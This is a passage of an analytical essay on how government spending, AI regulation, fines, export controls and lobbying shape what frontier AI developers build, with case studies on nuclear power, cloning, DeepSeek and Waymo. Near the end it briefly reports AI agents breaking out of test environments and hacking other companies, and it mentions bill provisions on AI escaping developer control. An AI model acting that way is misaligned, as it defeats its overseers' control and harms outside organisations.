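*p* × *V* > *C* − *R*,

where *V* is the harm it expects from falling decisively behind and *p* is how much the project reduces the chance of that. Suppose a training program costs $100 billion and would earn $60 billion, so investors refuse. If officials think it makes a $5 trillion defeat two percentage points less likely, it is worth $100 billion to them, far more than the $40 billion that is missing.

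The rival government can do the same calculation. If it responds with its own program, the odds return to where they started and both countries have spent the money. Neither can safely stop alone, though both would gain from stopping together if each could verify that the other had stopped. Such spending can therefore continue even when it produces no revenue or lasting advantage.

It also depends on *V* and *p*, which nobody can measure. A chip has a market price, but these two numbers are officials' judgments, based partly on what they hear from companies that want subsidies. To predict how long a government will keep paying, a forecaster has to study its fears and politics, much as a forecaster of OpenAI's early years had to study what a few people believed about scaling.

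The space race suggests how much a frightened government will spend. In 1966, NASA received about 4.4% of the US federal budget for a program with almost no prospect of revenue. The same share today would be roughly $300 billion a year, less than half of the $730 billion that analysts expected the large cloud companies to invest in 2026. If investors lost confidence, government spending on that scale could replace only part of the private money, and it would probably go to military uses and domestic chip plants before chatbots.

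NASA's share of the US federal budget had fallen to about 1% by 1975. Americans had reached the Moon first, and voters saw little reason to keep paying for a race they had won. AI has no finish line that both sides would recognize, so governments that start funding it out of fear may find it harder to stop.

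## How regulation changes what is profitable to build

Besides buying and subsidizing AI, governments make rules that change how much a developer can earn from a given system. According to the economic argument, developers choose what to build, within the law, based on expected profit. A forecaster who relies on this argument needs to know how laws change profits and whether anyone can predict those laws.

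### Four ways a rule changes a release

A rule can make a developer pay for harm its model causes (liability), reveal what it knows about the model (disclosure), or get permission before selling the model (approval). It can also restrict the developer's access to chips, power and other inputs (control of inputs).

Suppose a developer has almost finished a model that it can sell for ten months before a better one replaces it. Customers would pay $400 million a month, and serving them would take $200 million a month of compute. The remaining work before release will take another $500 million of compute, so the developer expects to gain $1.5 billion. But there is a 10% chance that criminals will use the model for an attack that costs outsiders $20 billion. Safeguards costing $400 million would cut that chance to 1%.

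| Rule | Gain without safeguards | Gain with safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| None | $1.5 billion | $1.1 billion |
| Liability for the full damage | −$0.5 billion | $0.9 billion |
| Disclosure of the risk | $0.9 billion | $1.1 billion |
| Approval, with a two-month review | Release forbidden | $0.7 billion |
| Input controls that raise compute prices by half | $0.25 billion | −$0.15 billion |

With no rule, the developer skips the safeguards. If it is liable for damage, it expects to pay $2 billion without them and $200 million with them, so it adds them. Liability works only if victims can prove which model did the damage and the developer can afford to pay. A developer cannot pay in full for a disaster that costs more than the company is worth.

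The disclosure row is based on the assumption that 30% of customers would leave if they learned of the risk. If only 10% left, the developer would lose $200 million, half the cost of the safeguards, so it would disclose the risk and continue without them.

Approval is expensive mainly because of the delay. The model becomes obsolete on the same date no matter when sales begin, so a two-month review costs the developer $400 million. A six-month review would leave only four months of sales, and the developer would abandon even the safer version.

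Input controls are the least targeted of the four because they raise the cost of a careful release as much as that of a careless one. In this example, they even make the safeguards unaffordable. But they also give developers a strong reason to find designs that need less compute.

### Nuclear power in the United States

Nuclear power is the usual example of an industry that regulation stopped. *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors*, by Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus (2016), found that inflation-adjusted construction costs for American reactors begun between 1967 and 1972 and finished before 1979 rose from $600–900 per kilowatt of capacity to about $1,800–2,500. Utilities placed their last orders of that era in 1978 and eventually canceled every reactor they had ordered after 1973.

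Safety rules caused part of this. Regulators often changed their requirements while a plant was under construction, so builders had to tear out finished work and redo it. The delays also added interest. A utility that spends $1 billion evenly over six years at 10% interest owes about $1.35 billion when the plant opens. If the work takes twelve years, it owes about $1.87 billion.

Orders for nuclear plants stopped before the accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979, so the accident can't explain why. Slower growth in demand is a better explanation. American electricity use had grown about 7% a year, which doubles it in ten years. After the oil crisis of 1973, growth fell to between 2% and 3%, and at 2.5% doubling takes 28 years. Utilities no longer needed many of the plants they had ordered, and they canceled coal plants too.

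Comparing nuclear plants with coal plants also helps to separate the causes of rising costs. The energy analyst Charles Komanoff calculated in *Power Plant Cost Escalation* (1981) that between 1971 and 1978 the cost of building a nuclear plant rose 142% after inflation, and that of a coal plant 68%. Coal plants had no reactor rules to follow, though they did face new pollution rules. Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues, in *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (2020), attributed more than half of the increase between 1976 and 1987 to "soft" costs such as supervising workers. Some of that supervision existed to satisfy regulators, so the study doesn't rule out regulation as a cause.

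The most recent test of licensing reform suggests that poor construction management matters a great deal. The United States changed its rules so that a builder could get permission both to build a reactor and to operate it before starting work. Georgia Power and its partners used the new process for two reactors at the Vogtle plant, which still cost more than $30 billion, over twice the original estimate. Regulation probably made American reactors substantially more expensive, but weak demand, high interest rates and bad management could have ended most orders anyway.

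### Human cloning

Scottish scientists announced in February 1997 that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult cell. Within two weeks President Clinton barred federal money for cloning humans. Britain made reproductive cloning a crime in 2001, and dozens of other countries banned it. Nobody is known to have cloned a person.

Regulation may not be the only reason for this, because the method also rarely worked. Dolly was the only lamb from 277 attempts. Nobody reported success with the technique in monkeys until 2018, when Chinese researchers described two healthy births after placing 79 embryos in 21 surrogate mothers. A clinic with that success rate would have had few customers and many lawsuits in any country. People who want children also have good substitutes, such as donated eggs and sperm.

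The US Congress never banned human cloning. The House of Representatives voted for a ban in 2001 and 2003, but the Senate didn't. Several states have their own bans, and the Food and Drug Administration says that anyone who wants to clone a person needs its permission. If the law had been the main obstacle, someone would probably have tried openly in a place where no statute forbade it.

An American company legally clones dogs for about $50,000 each. It has enough customers to stay in business, but pet cloning has remained a luxury for a few owners. A legal market in human cloning might have been similarly small.

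The bans probably mattered more later, as the technique improved, because they kept respectable clinics and researchers away from it. They were also easy to pass, since no company was making money from human cloning or lobbying to protect it. Barnett and colleagues stressed that cloning gives nobody a quick competitive advantage. That no industry defended cloning is a second reason its history is a poor guide to whether governments could ban a profitable kind of AI.

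### American law in December 2026

Existing American laws on frontier models rely mostly on disclosure. California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. Its full duties apply to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train a model using more than 10^26 calculations, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). These developers must publish a safety framework and a summary of each new model's risk assessments. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger.

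SB 53 also lets the state fine a large developer for breaking its own safety framework, so a voluntary promise becomes a legal duty. A cautious company lawyer would therefore recommend promising less, which the developer can do because it writes the framework and may weaken it if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

Much of what developers disclose never reaches customers. Incident reports and assessments of models used inside the company go to state officials, and SB 53 exempts them from public records requests. The law also defines an incident narrowly. If an agent broke into another company's computers without injuring anyone, that would probably not count unless the damage was enormous or the model had deceived its developer.

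New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and requires them to register and file quarterly risk assessments (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). The state attorney general has set up a unit to enforce it (EconoTimes, 2026, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*). In July, Governor Kathy Hochul also restricted an input to AI development by ordering a year-long halt to the construction of large data centers in the state (Spangler, 2026).

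Illinois's SB 315 also starts in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). The law firm Morrison Foerster calls SB 315 the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028.

Congress has passed nothing comparable, but members have put forward three serious proposals. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

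| Proposal | Who tests the models | What else it would do |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | Set binding standards; make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against outsiders; allow limits on the growth of capabilities or inputs |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organizations | Require approval before release |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organizations | Set no binding federal safety standards |

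The SAFE AI Act would use all four mechanisms, and it is the only one of the three with a Republican backer. But most of its measures would take 18 months to start. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, it will grow about elevenfold in that time.

For now, the federal government relies on promises. In September, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an accord with the White House. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes the accord as self-regulation. In December, the companies agreed to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum internal standards in place by January 31. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

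These promises may still have some force. Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act's licensing would in effect formalize the administration's current approach to releases. A developer that expects officials to object to a launch has reason to cooperate even without a statute. But an informal practice is much harder to forecast than a statute, because officials can change it overnight.

### Fines and revenue

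In California, the maximum fine is $1 million per violation. New York State Senate's *Violations* (2026) sets the maximum at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of $17 billion is about $185 million a day, or $1 million every eight minutes and $3 million every 23 minutes. In the hypothetical release, a $1 million fine would reduce the gain by less than 0.1%.

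Both states had considered larger fines. A late amendment to SB 53 cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis by the California Legislature, and an earlier version of the RAISE Act, preserved in Counsel Stack's *Violations* (2026), also allowed $10 million. SB 1047, the stricter California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have tied fines to the cost of training compute. FPF's *California's SB 53* gives the limits as 10% of that cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones. For a model like Grok 4, whose training compute cost about half a billion dollars, the maximum would have been about $50 million for a first violation and $150 million for later ones.

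New York also has a rule similar to a license, which forbids a large developer to operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement (New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure*, 2026). The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day plus any fees owed, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* (2026). That daily fine is small for a large developer, since Anthropic earns $1,000 in about half a second.

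In *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*, the law firm Steptoe warns clients that a violation risks both fines and the loss of public goodwill. A lawsuit by a state attorney general would worry business customers and shareholders far more than the fine. These risks give developers a good reason to file their paperwork, but much less reason to delay a profitable model.

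The European Union's AI Act has larger penalties. Its rules arrive in stages:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| February 2025 | Bans on practices such as social scoring |
| August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models |
| August 2026 | Power of the European Commission to enforce those duties |
| August 2027 | The same duties for models already on sale before August 2025 |
| December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit |
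| August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products |

EU negotiators agreed in May 2026 to postpone the last two stages, which had been due in August 2026 and August 2027. European companies had complained about the cost, and the technical standards they needed weren't ready.

The Commission can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide revenue in the previous year, or €15 million if that is more. OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion in 2025, so a fine in late 2026 could reach about $390 million, which is nearly three days of revenue at its current run rate. The Commission can also tell a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, which would cost a company with many European customers far more than the fine.

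### Export controls and Chinese models

American chip export controls have affected what companies build much more than any of these laws. In October 2022, the US government stopped Nvidia from selling its best AI chips to China without a license. To comply, Nvidia built the H800, a version of the H100 that calculates just as fast but exchanges data with neighboring chips at 400 gigabytes a second instead of 900. The government restricted the H800 a year later, so Nvidia designed the weaker H20. When the government restricted the H20 too in April 2025, Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion.

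DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800 chips. Its technical report of December 2024 put the cost of the final run at $5.6 million, assuming each chip rented for $2 an hour. V3 needed 2.8 million chip-hours, while Meta had used 30.8 million for the largest Llama 3.1 model a few months earlier. Many commentators concluded that a shortage of chips had forced DeepSeek to become efficient, and that the export controls had backfired.

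Some of V3's design looks like a response to the H800's slow connections. DeepSeek's engineers limited how many groups of chips each token's data could travel to, and reserved 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip for communication. They had more to gain from overlapping communication with calculation on H800s than they would have had on H100s. Suppose a job needs 60 hours of calculation, plus 20 hours of communication on H100s or 45 hours on H800s. If the two happen at the same time, the job takes 60 hours on either chip, which saves 43% of the time on H800s but only 25% on H100s.

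Scarcity raised the reward for this kind of engineering, but the reward was already large for companies with plenty of H100s. V3's efficiency also came mainly from a technique that had little to do with the controls: the model uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion adjustable numbers for each token. Google had published very large models of this type in 2021, before the controls existed. Meta knew the technique and chose a simpler design because it was easier to train reliably.

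Companies with abundant chips were also becoming more efficient. In February 2025 Google charged $0.40 per million output tokens for Gemini 2.0 Flash, while DeepSeek charged $1.10 for V3, though Google's lower price may reflect a thinner margin rather than lower costs. Dario Amodei argued that V3's cost was roughly in line with the existing trend. He was also campaigning for stricter controls, and the idea that scarcity makes companies more efficient would have weakened his case.

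The $5.6 million figure leaves out earlier research, failed experiments and the cost of buying the chips. SemiAnalysis estimated in early 2025 that DeepSeek's servers had cost about $1.6 billion. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money.

The evidence suggests that US export controls pushed Chinese developers to get more out of each chip, especially in communication between chips, while leaving them with fewer chips for experiments and customers. The controls might have restricted supply more if they had been easier to enforce. In December 2026, members of Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about chips that allegedly reached China through a company called Megaspeed. Hashim and colleagues report that Huang said he hadn't known of any diversion.

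### Waymo and the freeways

California's treatment of Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent, is a clear recent case of a regulator stopping an AI product. After its cars drove into freeway construction zones in May 2026, Waymo suspended freeway rides, recalled the cars to update their software, and prepared to return to Bay Area freeways at the end of July (Barmann, 2026, *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall*).

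In November, three Waymo cars entered a closed construction area on Highway 101, and another seemed to try to get around police who were holding back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from freeways starting November 11. According to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, the department found "an imminent hazard to public safety", and the ban will last until Waymo shows that it has fixed the problem.

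According to Waymo, the construction-zone incidents caused no injuries or collisions (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). A liability rule would therefore have cost the company nothing. The department was still able to act by changing the state permit that Waymo needs to operate.

If a tenth of Waymo's half a million weekly rides used freeways and brought in $20 each, losing them all would cost the company $1 million a week until the software works. That weekly loss equals the maximum fine under SB 53. The real loss is probably smaller, because many passengers will accept a slower route. Still, the order makes software that can recognize a closed road much more valuable than it was in October.

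The order also had effects outside California, where the state has no authority. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo stopped freeway rides in all its markets. All the cars presumably run similar software, and an accident in Phoenix a week after the order would have been very hard to defend.

The ban's safety benefit is harder to judge. Fortune reported in November that Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles found 82% fewer injury crashes than with comparable human drivers. If that advantage holds on freeways, the ban could cause some injuries by sending passengers back to human drivers. But most of those miles were probably on city streets, and an average over all crashes could easily hide the danger to construction workers.

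### Who pays for the rules

The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries usually get the regulation they want and that this regulation mainly benefits them. If he is right, the law doesn't limit profit-seeking independently of companies, because they spend money to influence it.

Such spending can easily pay for itself. In the hypothetical release, the approval rule cut the developer's gain by $0.8 billion, from $1.5 billion to $0.7 billion. A $50 million campaign would recover its cost on that model alone if it made the rule about six percentage points less likely to pass. Leading the Future, a political group that opposes strict AI rules, raised $125 million in 2025, much of it from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Meta set aside $65 million for state elections. On the other side, Anthropic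 gave $20 million in February 2026 to a group that supports candidates who favor regulation.

Anthropic has long asked for regulation, so its own proposal is a good test. In October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, explains that the bill would require outside evaluations but let evaluators certify themselves, so they could compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding audit. To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would consider the harm to the developer from blocking it. The bill would also override the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois.

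These are roughly the rules a profit-seeking developer would choose, with some disclosure, weak approval and no stricter state laws. Hashim credits the draft with good provisions on security and on AI that escapes its developer's control, which a purely self-interested company might have left out. Another possible motive is that Anthropic had reason to fear giving officials the power to block its models, because the Trump administration had already imposed sanctions on it. After the criticism, Anthropic said its wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and would be revised.

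One reply to Stigler's argument is that legislatures have passed AI laws over industry opposition. The strength of this reply depends on which companies opposed which law. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, while Anthropic asked for changes and then wrote that the benefits of the amended bill probably outweighed its costs. Newsom vetoed the bill. Its weaker successor, SB 53, passed the state assembly by 45 votes to 7 and became law.

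The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 53* (2025) lists eight opponents of the bill, including the California Chamber of Commerce and the trade groups TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association. None is an AI developer, and Anthropic had endorsed the bill. However, Google and Meta belong to the Computer & Communications Industry Association, so a company can stay off the list while a group it helps fund opposes the bill.

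New York followed a similar pattern. OpenAI and Anthropic both spoke well of the RAISE Act after the governor brought it closer to California's law, but Leading the Future, backed by Brockman's money, chose the act's sponsor, Alex Bores, as its first target. The two companies disagreed more openly about liability. In 2026 OpenAI supported an Illinois bill, SB 3444, that would have protected developers from many lawsuits over catastrophic harm if they published safety reports, and Anthropic opposed it.

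SB 53 and the RAISE Act are therefore weak counterexamples. They passed against the wishes of trade groups, but only after legislators had removed most of what would have cost developers money. Export controls are a much stronger counterexample. Nvidia, one of the most valuable companies in the world, has fought them for years, and Huang called them a failure in 2025. Nvidia lost billions of dollars because officials cared more about China's military than about the company's sales. It later won some relief, including President Trump's decision that December to allow sales of its H200 chip to China in return for 25% of the revenue.

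Events can also quickly outweigh political spending. In June 2026, a bipartisan House draft would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Over the summer, AI agents broke out of test environments and hacked other companies. In September, dozens of advocacy groups cited those incidents in a letter published by ARI (2026), which asked the Senate for binding standards that left stronger state laws in place. By December, none of the three main proposals would have overridden those stronger laws. A forecaster who looked only at political spending in June would probably have expected them to override state laws. Congress has not yet passed any of the three.
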